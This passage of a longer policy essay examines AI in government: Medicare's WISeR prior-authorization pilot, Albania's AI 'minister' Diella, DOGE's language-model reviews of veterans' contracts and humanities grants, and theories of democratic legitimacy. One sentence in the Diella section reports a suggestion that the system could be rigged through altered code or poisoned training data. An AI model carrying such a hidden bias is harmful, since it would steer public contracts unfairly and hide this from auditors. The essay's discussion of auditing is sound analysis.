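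On 1 January 2026 CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, began a six-year pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model. It covers traditional Medicare patients in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Treatments that need prior approval include deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease and keyhole surgery for arthritic knees (Axios, *Medicare's prior authorization has doctors on edge*, 2025). CMS chose one technology firm for each state and encouraged the firms to use AI.

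The AI can help approve a request, but a human clinician must review every denial. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model*, a doctor can resubmit a denied request and discuss it with the firm's clinicians. Doctors can also treat the patient without requesting approval and submit the bill for a detailed review afterwards. Neither patients nor doctors can opt out of the pilot.

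The law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains that a doctor who has been refused approval can appeal only after performing the treatment and submitting a claim. This is a serious weakness in the appeals process, because someone has to risk paying for the treatment to challenge Medicare's refusal to cover it.

CMS pays each firm a percentage of the value of the requests that the firm still refuses after any resubmissions. Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reports that the foundation says this share can be as high as 20%. At that rate, a firm would earn $1,000 for refusing a doctor's request for a $5,000 procedure if the refusal stood.

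| What happens | Firm's payment |
|---|---|
| The firm approves the request | $0 |
| The firm refuses, and the patient goes without | $1,000 |
| The firm refuses but has a poor quality score, which cuts its pay by 10% | $900 |
| The firm refuses, the patient has the procedure anyway and wins an appeal | $0 |

If the firm thinks a refusal has a 90% chance of losing on appeal, the refusal is still worth $100 on average, before the cost of the review. In practice the chance of losing the money is much smaller, because few people will pay for a procedure in the hope of winning later. CMS has some control over the worst abuses, because a firm that refused everything would risk its contract, but much less over doubtful cases, where the firm can defend either answer.

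The regional contractors that usually process Medicare claims have no such incentive. Hanson points out in the Newsweek article *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that their pay covers the cost of the reviews, so they earn nothing extra by refusing.

### The first three months

Much of the public evidence comes from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) obtained by suing CMS. EFF campaigns on digital rights and opposes the way CMS has run the pilot, but the records are the agency's own.

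Firms were supposed to answer within three days. On 6 February CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey firm, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days. Three weeks later it told Zyter, in Arizona, that no letters had gone out. One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, according to one status report. Genzeon accepted full responsibility for its backlog, while Zyter blamed technical problems and a late start, and said clinical reviews had continued.

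The Ohio firm, Innovaccer, had warned CMS about a month before the launch that its software was unfinished. CMS would not delay, so Innovaccer said it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Two firms elsewhere together refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix in Washington, refused more than it approved. A patient's chance of approval could therefore depend on whether the firm handling the request had finished its software.

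Twenty thousand refusals in three months is about 160 per firm each working day. Whether the firms' clinicians can examine that many properly depends on how many clinicians there are and how much they rely on the AI's recommendation. The number of patients who went without treatment is probably lower than the number of refusals, because a doctor can correct the paperwork and resubmit the request.

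Tahir (2026), in *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*, reported that doctors and patients found the trial "horrendous". An Ohio medical provider described watching three patients in deep pain cry because they had heard nothing about their spinal procedures. Hanson describes a survey of 16 Washington hospitals in which approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two. Hospitals with bad experiences had more reason to answer, but the agency's own letters confirm that delays were common.

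### Fewer procedures, for better or worse

CMS argues that the treatments selected for the pilot are open to fraud or often do patients little good. It cites an estimate that waste accounts for about a quarter of American health spending. Medicare Advantage plans already use AI to review requests, and a firm loses its payment when a patient wins an appeal. Jeff Levin-Scherz, a doctor who writes about employers' health costs, notes in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (2026) that refusing an operation with no clear benefit also spares the patient its side effects.

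The first independent study found a large drop in use of the targeted treatments. Researchers compared health records from the six states with records from the rest of the country, from two years before the launch to six months after it, according to the University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use*. Steroid injections for back pain fell 15% relative to the trend elsewhere, and the other targeted treatments fell about 20%. Use did not change significantly for treatments that CMS had planned to include but never did, so the approval requirement itself probably caused the drop.

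The effect on injections shrank from about 21% in the first quarter to 9% in the second. Doctors may have learned how to fill in the requests, or the firms may have cleared their early backlogs. Michael Barnett, one of the researchers, said the extra work might bring little lasting change in who gets care. The pilot's success depends on whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary, which the researchers could not determine.

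Appeals might help to answer this, but in June 2026 a group of lawmakers complained that CMS had released no comprehensive data on the pilot. In their letter (Rep. DelBene's office, 2026), they cited a 2018 inspection of Medicare Advantage, which found that 75% of appealed denials were overturned. Only about 1% of denials were appealed, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the true error rate may be well below 75%. But with so few appeals, a firm paid for each refusal would lose little money even if most of its refusals were wrong.

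### Congress tries to stop the pilot

CMS introduced WISeR through a notice, without a vote in Congress. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided that the notice was legally a rule and that CMS should have submitted it to Congress before it took effect. In *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), GAO reasoned that the notice substantially affected the rights of patients and medical providers, and found that it effectively transferred decisions about some claims to the private firms.

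The ruling let senators force a vote on repeal. On 16 July they voted 50 to 46, along party lines, against taking up a resolution by Ron Wyden, a Democrat. Some lawmakers blamed the pilot for delaying older people's care, Olsen (2026) reports in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*.

Opposition came from some Republicans as well as Democrats. In June the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had approved a spending bill that would have barred federal funding for WISeR. The bill stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary spending law that left the pilot running.

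That law expires on 11 December 2026, which gives opponents another chance, and Democrats take control of both chambers in January. The pilot was still operating in early December and is due to run until the end of 2031. CMS has said it may add more regions and treatments. A 2025 planning document mentions cancer treatment and air ambulances as possibilities, where a delay of even a few days could do far more harm than for a knee operation.

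### Insulation that nobody voted for

When a legislature makes a central bank independent, it debates the change, writes down a goal and decides who will supervise the bank. Care software can become insulated from political pressure without any of these steps. Officials buy a system they do not fully understand, the vendor controls the details, and even the people who are supposed to be in charge find it difficult to change the rules.

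In *Procurement as Policy*, Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) trace the problem to purchasing rules, which are meant to secure good prices and fair competition. As Levy and colleagues also noted, these rules can leave a vendor's developers to make policy decisions, such as whether wrongly refusing a claim is worse than wrongly paying one. Usually only a losing bidder can challenge the contract, so a disabled person whose care depends on the software has no say in the purchase.

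Mulligan and Bamberger cite a study in which Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman requested records on six algorithmic programs from 42 agencies in 23 states. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied its algorithm and explained in detail how it was developed. Most of the other agencies had no record of what problem the algorithm was supposed to solve, and most did not have access to the algorithm, so a governor who wanted to change its weights would first have to ask the vendor what they were.

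Secrecy can also prevent courts from learning how software works. Wisconsin judges used a commercial program called COMPAS to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. Eric Loomis challenged its use in his sentencing, partly because it might treat men and women differently. The state's highest court heard the case but never established how the program used gender. In 2017 the federal government advised the US Supreme Court not to hear the case, partly because the program's use of gender was still unclear.

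The people affected also differ in political influence. WISeR affects older voters, doctors and hospitals, and within seven months their complaints had led to a Senate vote. Arkansas's home-care recipients relied on Legal Aid lawyers and judges. WISeR survived, so influence does not guarantee victory, but it does force politicians to take a position. When the people affected lack influence, the software's complexity can keep politicians from intervening much as a law would, because no politician has a strong reason to find out what the software does.

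Mulligan and Bamberger propose treating the design of such systems as policymaking, with public participation and published reasons. They also want "contestable design", which lets people see and question the settings that involve value judgments. If Arkansas had sent each recipient a list of the medical conditions that affected their hours, someone with diabetes could have noticed within days that diabetes was missing.

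### What the software replaced

Supporters of care software can fairly reply that nurses' discretion was also inconsistent and hard to challenge. Two nurses could approve different hours for people with the same needs, and neither would have to state how much weight she gave to a weak grip or a helpful daughter. If one nurse forgot about diabetes, only her own patients lost hours, and probably nobody found out. Once lawyers discovered the same omission in the program, the state could identify everyone it affected. Research on homelessness caseworkers found that human discretion is not always erratic, but care recipients had no easy way to check whether their nurses were consistent.

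This argument strongly supports using a rule that people can inspect, but only weakly supports the cuts in Arkansas. Suppose one nurse would give a man 50 hours a week and another would give him 30. A consistent rule could give everyone like him 40. A program that gave them all 23 hours, 43% less than 40, would be equally consistent, but the state would also have decided to spend much less on them. Officials could have put the decision to spend less to a vote separately from the choice of software.

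Human judgment also remained part of the process. Kevin De Liban, the Legal Aid lawyer who represented the Arkansas recipients, said one assessor recorded that a man had no foot problems because he was an amputee.

WISeR limits the discretion of doctors in traditional Medicare, which generally pays them for each procedure. A doctor therefore earns more by giving a doubtful injection than by advising against it. Checking such requests is reasonable, but under WISeR the reviewing firms gain from denying them. CMS could keep the reviews and remove the firms' bias by paying them for the cost of their work, as it already pays its regional contractors, and by letting patients appeal before treatment.

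## Albanian contracts and American grants: AI run by the executive

The executives of Albania and the United States have used AI for purposes they stated openly, whereas disabled people in Arkansas lost hours of care partly because officials did not understand the software they had bought. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, promised in 2025 that an AI "minister" called Diella would free public contracts from corruption, but there is no good evidence that Diella has yet decided who gets a contract. In the same year, American officials used AI to pick out contracts and grants to cancel. All these systems are language models, so they are closer to modern AI than the formulas for kidneys or exam grades.

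### From chatbot to minister

The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) runs e-Albania, the website Albanians use for public services. The agency launched Diella as a chatbot in January 2025, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, reports that the agency used technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. Diella answered questions and helped people find official documents.

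On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella as a cabinet member in charge of public procurement, the state's purchases of goods, services and building work. Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favouritism, according to Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). The law firm Akin Gump, in *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), took this to mean that Diella would assess each bid independently. Rama also had a diplomatic reason to act, since Albania hopes to join the European Union by 2030 and is under pressure to reduce corruption.

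Diella's legal position was much weaker than the announcement suggested. The president's decree appointing Rama contained one article on the subject, which made the prime minister responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of the virtual minister (AI World). The president's office said the article gave Rama a specific function, according to Euronews Albania's *How Will the Appointment of the ‘Virtual Minister’ Be Carried Out?*. When journalists asked whether this broke the constitution, the president avoided calling Diella's role a ministerial post (CP24's *Albania’s leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025)).

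Diella was also missing from the decree that named the rest of the cabinet. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) points out that the constitution requires every minister to be a natural person. The article on Diella gave it no power to reject a bid and no protection from the prime minister's instructions.

The opposition called the arrangement unconstitutional. When the government played a speech by Diella's avatar in parliament on 18 September, opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. *Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that opposition members thought Diella would help the government hide corruption, but that they did not explain how.

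In *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, Kayser-Bril suggests that someone could make the program favour certain bidders by altering its code or adding misleading examples to its training data. If nobody outside could audit the program, the interference might leave no visible trace. Kayser-Bril had no evidence that anyone had done this.

### What Diella has done since

DW found that by October 2025 the government had released no details of Diella's training data, code or human supervision. Besmir Semanaj, an IT specialist, told the broadcaster that Diella was "just a chatbot".

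Experts at the German Council on Foreign Relations took a more favourable view. In December 2025, according to Charter97, they credited Diella with making procurement decisions more efficient and impartial. That is hard to reconcile with the Albanian government's later statements, which describe the use of AI in procurement as still to come. In September 2026 the economy minister, Delina Ibrahimaj, said the target for introducing it was autumn 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. A few weeks later, a headline in Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi”, Ibrahimaj* had her saying that use would begin in autumn 2026.

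In November 2026 Rama presented a new procurement system built around a central purchasing body. *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an account of the event by the government's Media and Information Agency, says technology will support every step but people will still make the decisions. Diella will assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so firms no longer have to collect the paperwork themselves. It will also help draft technical specifications, calculate the maximum price and examine bids. Rama said the government was now ready to start building the system.

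The November plan gives up the main attraction of the original promise, that nobody could bribe the decision-maker, because a company can try to bribe the official who chooses the winner. But a losing bidder can find out who made the decision, and a court can question that person. Diella could still make corruption harder if the government published the system's assessment of each bid beside the final decision. An official who passed over the highest-ranked bid would then have to explain why.

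Rama argued that procurement had already improved. Contracts negotiated directly, without competition, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% last year. The share of Albanian contracts that attracted only one bid was 23% in 2025, compared with 32.3% in the European Union. These figures are encouraging, but they don't measure whether the bidders were really competing.

### The investigation of AKSHI

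In December 2025 SPAK, Albania's special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime, took action against the agency that had built Diella. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reports that a court then placed the director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, and the deputy director, Hava Delibashi, under house arrest. Prosecutors suspected them of belonging to a criminal group that manipulated the agency's tenders. They accused others of taking part in sham bids, which would make a rigged tender look competitive in Rama's statistics.

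The investigation covers 19 tenders worth up to about €59 million in total, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026). Prosecutors allege that the group picked winners in advance, inflated contract values and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw complaints. Some of the agency's contracts were state secrets, which made outside scrutiny even harder. A court approved the seizure of assets worth more than €40 million, but an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested.

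By August 2026 prosecutors had charged the two managers but not indicted anyone, IntelliNews reported, citing the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project. The suspect tenders did not include Diella's development. By July Karçanaj was no longer under house arrest but had to report to the authorities, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She was still reporting to prosecutors on 12 October, and the investigation was continuing (Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*). No court has convicted her or Delibashi.

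The allegations show why a program that judges bids fairly would not be enough, though even if true they would not prove that anyone tampered with Diella. Suppose the state wants a data centre, and three firms offer adequate designs.

| Firm | Price | Earlier contracts with the agency |
|---|---|---|
| A | €8 million | 0 |
| B | €9 million | 1 |
| C | €10 million | 4 |

An official who has taken money from C requires bidders to have completed at least three contracts with the agency. Even a program that applies the rules faithfully has to exclude A and B, so C wins and the public pays €2 million more than necessary. Gazeta Shqip reports that prosecutors suspect AKSHI's tender criteria favoured particular companies in much this way.

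Rama's plan to use Diella on specifications as well as bids could help, because a program could compare the three-contract condition with the conditions in similar tenders and flag it as unusual. But the agency would still control what the program looked for and who saw the warning. A firm threatened into withdrawing its complaint also needs police protection.

### Veterans' contracts marked for "munching"

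President Trump set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) in January 2025 to cut federal spending, and Elon Musk led its work. In February an executive order required the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to former soldiers, to review all its contracts within 30 days. The VA had about 76,000 contracts, so a hundred reviewers working every day would each have had to judge about 25 a day.

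Sahil Lavingia, a programmer who worked for DOGE for nearly two months, wrote a tool to do it faster. Truthout's *How DOGE Created an Error-Prone AI Program*, which republishes an investigation by the newsroom ProPublica, reports that he finished the first version on his second day and used AI to write some of the code.

The tool sent contract text to a language model along with a prompt, a set of written instructions. Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces part of the prompt. The model had to describe who held the contract, what it provided and who benefited, then label it "munchable" (suitable for cancellation) or not. Diversity programmes and services that the VA's own employees could easily provide were munchable, but medical records systems and other technology that directly supported patient care were not.

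Those instructions required information that the model did not have, because a contract does not show whether a hospital has anyone free to take over the work. According to ProPublica, the administration was also aiming to cut around 80,000 of the VA's nearly 500,000 staff, and the VA did not explain how the remaining employees would absorb the extra work.

The tool also made basic errors. It read only about the first 10,000 characters of each contract. It valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000, and it marked a contract for internet service as munchable. Lavingia told ProPublica, "I'm sure mistakes were made."

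Nobody has published an overall error rate. Even a fairly accurate tool can produce a bad list when most contracts are useful. Suppose that 100 contracts in every 1,000 are wasteful, and that the tool catches 80% of these but also flags 10% of the useful ones:

wasteful contracts flagged: 100 × 0.8 = 80

useful contracts flagged: 900 × 0.1 = 90

More than half of the 170 contracts on the list would be useful, so the quality of the human review matters a great deal.

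In its defence, the VA said its own contracting experts and senior staff reviewed contracts several times before cancelling any. Its press secretary praised DOGE's vetting as a "commonsense precedent". The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts, while the VA said it had ended nearly 600 overall, according to The Jackpot's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*. Reviewers may have rejected many of the tool's suggestions, or they may not have reached them yet. The VA did not give Democrats in Congress the details that would have settled the question. Scott Amey of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told ProPublica that the VA's "stonewalling" gave him no confidence in the review.

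The models were outdated even in 2025. A model from late 2026 could read each contract in full and would be less likely to misread its price. Without accurate staffing records, it still could not determine which services a hospital could provide itself. It would also still be carrying out DOGE's decision about which kinds of spending to cut.

### Humanities grants and an undefined term

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is a federal agency that funds research, museums, books and other cultural work. In April 2025 it ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million in total. The NEH normally awards grants after a review of their merits. SDNY Blog's *"The Devil Made Me Do It" Defense Rejected* describes how DOGE officials instead had grants from the Biden years checked for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology".

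Two DOGE officials admitted under oath that they had used ChatGPT to review humanities grants, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. They asked it whether each grant's description related "at all" to DEI and told it to answer yes or no with an explanation of under 120 characters. They did not tell it what they meant by DEI, according to Kornfield's *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*.

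The prompt's wording left ChatGPT to define DEI, and the phrase "at all" encouraged a very broad definition. One of the projects labelled as DEI was an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union, according to PBS's *Judge finds Trump’s DOGE-led cancellation of humanities grants unconstitutional*. The prompt did not cover the quality of the book, which a scholar reading the proposal could have judged.

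Scholarly associations and the Authors Guild sued. On 7 May 2026 federal judge Colleen McMahon ruled for them without a trial. She held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal treatment. She also held that Congress had not authorized DOGE to choose which grants to end. The NEH's chair had signed the notices, but McMahon found that DOGE officials had "exercised decisive authority".

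The government argued that any discrimination between viewpoints was ChatGPT's doing, so there was no constitutional problem. McMahon rejected this, writing that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument". English ministers had also blamed an algorithm, for exam grades, but as a political excuse rather than a legal defence. If the American government's defence had succeeded, officials could have avoided constitutional limits by asking a chatbot a vague question.

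McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The NEH has begun to restore the grants, according to the Free Speech Center's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. Her ruling does not prohibit using AI in grant decisions. If Congress halved the budget and the NEH used a language model to help its own reviewers compare the merits of projects, a court would face different questions.

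### Who controlled the systems

| | Diella | Veterans' contracts | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Remove corruption from tenders | Cut spending that does not benefit veterans | Remove grants linked to DEI and related subjects |
| Who controls the instructions | AKSHI, under the prime minister | A DOGE programmer | DOGE officials |
| What outsiders could learn about the instructions | Very little | The full prompt, which the programmer published | The question to ChatGPT, after a lawsuit |
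| Who makes the final decision | Officials, under the November 2026 plan | VA staff, by the VA's account | DOGE, according to the court |

The executive had similar power over the AI in both countries, although Rama presented Diella as protection from politics and DOGE's tools openly served a political programme. It chose the supplier, wrote the prompts or controlled the agency that did, and decided which records the model would receive. Tirana Times notes that AKSHI is under the prime minister's authority. If Rama disliked Diella's assessments, the decree would not stop him from ordering changes or replacing the system. In November 2026 he announced that a second virtual assistant, "Gjoni", would join Diella (24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual*).

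In a speech to parliament, Diella's avatar said it had "no personal ambition or interests". That may be true, but it does not make Diella independent. A calculator has no interests either, and it will produce a false total if someone enters false figures. A Federal Reserve governor has some independence because she can vote against the president's wishes and then go to court to keep her job. Diella has no comparable protection, and a court order preserving the software would achieve little if the government could still rewrite its prompt.

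An elected government may reasonably want to control its own purchasing software. But claiming that the software is independent is dangerous, because people may then think the government needs less scrutiny. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, complained to DW that Albanians were hearing that "pure intelligence" could replace parliamentary control of the government.

DOGE's defenders could argue that its approach was at least more honest, because Trump had won an election, his executive orders were public, and voters knew whom to blame for the cuts. This argument is fair for spending that Congress leaves to the president. It does not justify the humanities cuts, because even an elected president's instructions can exceed his authority. Congress had provided the money for purposes set out in law and had given DOGE no role in choosing the recipients.

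The VA tool also shows that a system can be open without being independent. Lavingia published his prompt, so experts could point to particular faults in it, but publication gave them no power over the tool. They could not point to such faults in Diella, although the Albanian government had promised complete transparency.

### How an outsider could check independence

To judge whether the system is independent, an outsider would first need to see the legal rules on who may change the prompt, switch to another model, dismiss the people in charge or end the supplier's contract. If the prime minister can do all of this by decree, the system is not independent, even if it treats bidders fairly now.

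The next requirement is a complete record of the prompts, model versions and data, including any that officials tried and discarded. Otherwise a ministry could test five prompts on the same tender and keep the one that favoured its preferred firm. An auditor who answers to parliament should hold a copy, because an agency under investigation could alter its own records.

The auditor could then rerun old cases. Suppose firms with ties to the ruling party came first in 40 of 100 tenders. The auditor removes only the firms' names and other identifying details and runs the program again. If the connected firms now come first in only 25, their identity probably affected the original results. The auditor would have to run both versions several times, because language models can give different rankings on identical data, as the homelessness study in St. Louis found.

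This test would miss the crooked data centre tender, since C would win with or without its name. To catch that kind of fraud, the auditor would also need the drafts of each specification, the name of whoever added each condition, and the complaints that firms made or withdrew. Interviews with losing bidders would help if they could speak safely.

Finally, the auditor should compare the system's recommendations with the final decisions. Even if the system is impartial, officials can still steer contracts to politically connected firms by following its recommendations when they favour those firms and overruling them when they don't.

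## What makes an unelected decision-maker legitimate

*Legitimacy* here means the right to allocate homes or contracts with software. An audit can show whether a government controls its allocation software, but not whether anyone has that right. Philosophers and political scientists disagree about how an unelected body can acquire legitimacy. They developed most of their theories for courts, agencies and the European Union, and some have since applied them to AI.

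Two requests from the housing example show where the theories differ. In one, the city council votes in public to raise the points given for each year of waiting from two to five. In the other, a minister calls the housing director to ask for a home for one family.

### Five sources of legitimacy

In 1970, the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two sources of legitimacy. *Input* legitimacy comes from citizens' participation, mainly through elections, and *output* legitimacy comes from policies that solve citizens' problems. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Schmidt (2012) added *throughput*, the quality of the process between input and output. She judges it by its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation.

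According to the theory of *public justification*, officials may use power over people only for reasons that those people can understand and could reasonably accept. Daniels and Sabin apply a similar idea in their conditions for rationing medicines.

The philosopher Philip Pettit bases legitimacy on freedom. He argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. On this view, power is legitimate only if the people subject to it can control it.

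| Source of legitimacy | Public vote to change the weight | Private request for one family |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation by voters | Legitimate if the law lets the council set weights | Illegitimate, because voters gave the minister no power to choose tenants |
| Good results | Depends on which results count | Possibly justified in a single case, but not as a regular practice |
| Fair procedure | Legitimate after notice and consultation | Illegitimate |
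| Public justification | Legitimate if the council gives reasons that the losers can recognise | Illegitimate, because no such reason favours this family alone |
| Freedom from arbitrary power | Legitimate if the losers can challenge it and may win a later vote | Illegitimate, and the minister's ability to ask is already a problem |

Judging by results gives the most surprising answers. If meeting need is the only result that counts, the secret favour to the minister's family can do more good than the council's public vote. Suppose the household in 100th place has a need score of 62 and has waited eight years, for a total of 78. The minister's family has just joined the list with a need score of 70. If the family takes the last home, the home goes to people with greater need. The council's vote, by contrast, may give a home to household B, with a need score of 50, while household A, with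 a score of 80, goes without.

Someone who judges by results can answer, probably correctly, that ministers who take such calls will mostly help people with connections, so the practice will serve people in need badly even if one call helps someone who needs it. The council can also reply that a long wait is a harm and that its vote reduces that harm. But somebody has to decide how much harm a year of waiting does, and nobody can settle who that should be by looking at results.

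The minister may have a better reason than friendship, such as a child's disability that the family's file omits. Public justification would allow a correction, but the same reason applies to every applicant whose file has a similar gap, so the family should use the review process open to all of them. Schmidt's work suggests another reason for requiring this, since she argues that corrupt or biased practices cast doubt on input and output as well as on the process. Once applicants know that the director takes calls, they have reason to distrust the other 99 allocations too.

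Pettit's theory counts most strongly against the council, because a majority can also hold arbitrary power, as Unionist councils did over Catholic applicants in Northern Ireland, and elections are little help to a group that always loses. The theory counts equally against insulation. If a law stops ministers from interfering but lets a software vendor change the points at will, the vendor holds arbitrary power over applicants instead.

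All five theories therefore reject the private request, at least as a practice, but they disagree about the vote. This disagreement matters more if a computer can predict an allocation's results better than councillors can.

### Danaher's argument against opaque algorithms

*The Threat of Algocracy* (Danaher, 2016) adapts an argument by David Estlund, a philosopher of democracy. Estlund rejected rule by experts, which seems to follow if good results make decisions legitimate, since some people presumably know better than others how to achieve those results. He objected that a government of experts could not justify its decisions to everyone in terms they could understand.

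By *algocracy* Danaher means government in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so limit what people can do. He isn't describing machines that seize power. Officials may adopt algorithms for the same reason that one might hand power to experts, because they get better results. His argument runs:

1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
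2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits people's ability to do so.
3. Such reliance therefore threatens legitimacy.

The first premise is Danaher's moral claim that legitimacy depends on both results and procedure. Someone who cared only about results could defend cruelty to a witness if it produced accurate evidence. Caring only about procedure has a similar problem, since it could lead someone to defend a respectful process that ended in disaster. Danaher doesn't require citizens to follow every line of code, but he thinks they must be able to examine and question the factors a system uses. For example, it is not enough for them to know that a tax program picks out likely evaders.

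Danaher gives three reasons for the second premise. Companies and agencies keep their programs secret, machine learning produces rules that programmers may not be able to interpret, and developers build new programs on top of old ones until hardly anyone can understand the whole system.

This premise is much stronger for some systems than for others. An applicant can check the city's points table with one multiplication and one addition. The British liver score has 28 inputs, and officials told Sarah Meredith that she would not understand it. With a language model, there may be no table of weights for anyone to inspect.

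Danaher's conclusion is weaker than his title suggests. He does not want governments to abandon algorithms, because they can improve services and may reduce officials' bias. He looks for ways to keep people involved, but finds each one inadequate. Human reviewers cannot examine a system that nobody can interpret. If experts can interpret it, citizens and courts will depend on those experts, which is close to the situation Estlund objected to.

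He also considered giving everyone a personal AI assistant to explain the government's systems, but doubted that this would work, because large organisations would still hold the data and other people would build the assistants. Such assistants are now common, and one could easily explain a points table to an applicant, but not a program whose rules and data the agency kept secret.

*The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, a reply to Danaher, argues that opacity removes legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of duties owed to the public. In Arkansas, for instance, secrecy was harmful because it kept people from discovering that the program ignored their diabetes. The reply adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be bound by these duties in the relevant sense. However, the officials who use the algorithms are still bound by them, so using an opaque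 algorithm can still be illegitimate.

### What voters and judges really know

Chomanski (2022) accepts most of Danaher's reasoning but weakens its central premise. He suggests that a lack of understanding and participation gives us some reason to think a decision is less legitimate, but does not make it illegitimate outright. A government that uses an opaque system must then justify doing so, and may succeed.

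He first sets a stricter standard for governments. If a city had to consult the public before changing a law, and invited everyone to a meeting they could reach only by helicopter, nobody would call it a proper consultation. Publishing an algorithm that takes months of training to understand is similar, and the burden falls most heavily on poor people, who are often the ones the algorithm ranks.

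Most voters also have little reason to learn. Suppose that a better housing policy is worth £1,000 to a voter whose ballot has a one in 100,000 chance of deciding the election. The expected gain from voting well is one penny, far less than the value of the evening it would take to study the points system. Economists call this *rational ignorance*. Chomanski cites city planners who gave residents mapping software so that they could take part in decisions. The planners found that few residents thought the software worth learning.

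He then turns to the officials whom algorithms might replace. In his imaginary cases, Queen Oona judges criminal trials. An ideal queen weighs the evidence and explains her reasons truthfully, but a realistic one is harsher when she is hungry or her polo team has lost. The realistic queen later gets advice from a sage who never explains herself. Independent auditors find that the queen's verdicts become more accurate, and that the sage would be more accurate still on her own. The queen decides to defer to the sage whenever they disagree.

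Chomanski thinks that each change improves on the realistic queen, even though her reasons, which were never very clear, become less so. In one study he cites, judges setting bail mentioned a complex set of factors, including defendants' ties to their community, but in practice they followed the prosecutor's recommendation. He concludes that if neither citizens nor judges know how judges decide, citizens may lose little with an opaque but accurate algorithm.

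The comparison with real officials is fair, and it weakens any demand that programs be more open than people have ever been. But it works much better for some tasks than for others. A defendant is either guilty or not, so a verdict can be accurate or inaccurate, although there may be no auditor who knows the truth. A prediction of how long a transplant patient will live can also be accurate or inaccurate. But whether a year of waiting should earn a patient two points or five is not a question of accuracy, so no auditor could check the answer.

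Rational ignorance is also only a limited objection to publishing the rules. An applicant who has just missed out on a home has good reason to study the housing formula, even if the average voter may never look at it. In Arkansas, a few Legal Aid lawyers learned enough about the program to help everyone it had harmed. A democracy can work when most people don't know most rules, as long as those who investigate can get the information and use it.

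### Explanations owed to everyone

*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) argues that officials owe explanations to the whole political community, not only to the person they have turned down. Lazar asks what power is for, how its holders use it and who has the right to hold it. Good results answer only the first question. His later lecture, *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), likewise holds that cost-benefit analysis cannot justify governing power without democratic authorisation.

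Lazar illustrates the need for openness with a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks residents at random, tells only those it has picked, and keeps no record. The next day a stranger orders you to pick up some rubbish. The town did choose this person, but neither of you can prove it. Lazar concludes that the stranger has no authority over you, because the town cannot give people authority in secret.

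Officials who govern with a computer system must be able to show what rules it applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, and whether a trivial change in the data would have reversed the result. They also need a record that traces each decision through the people who made it back to an elected body. Lazar cites the failure of Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of people demands to repay welfare benefits. It averaged their income, which was an inappropriate method, and this was discovered only through an explanation of how the system worked.

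One objection is that explanations matter less than results, since most of us would choose a treatment that works over one that a doctor can explain. Lazar replies that trials can test the treatment, and that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, whose interests match their own. Government systems often lack these safeguards. The firms that review treatment requests for Medicare's WISeR pilot, for instance, earn more when they refuse them, so patients have good reason to want an explanation.

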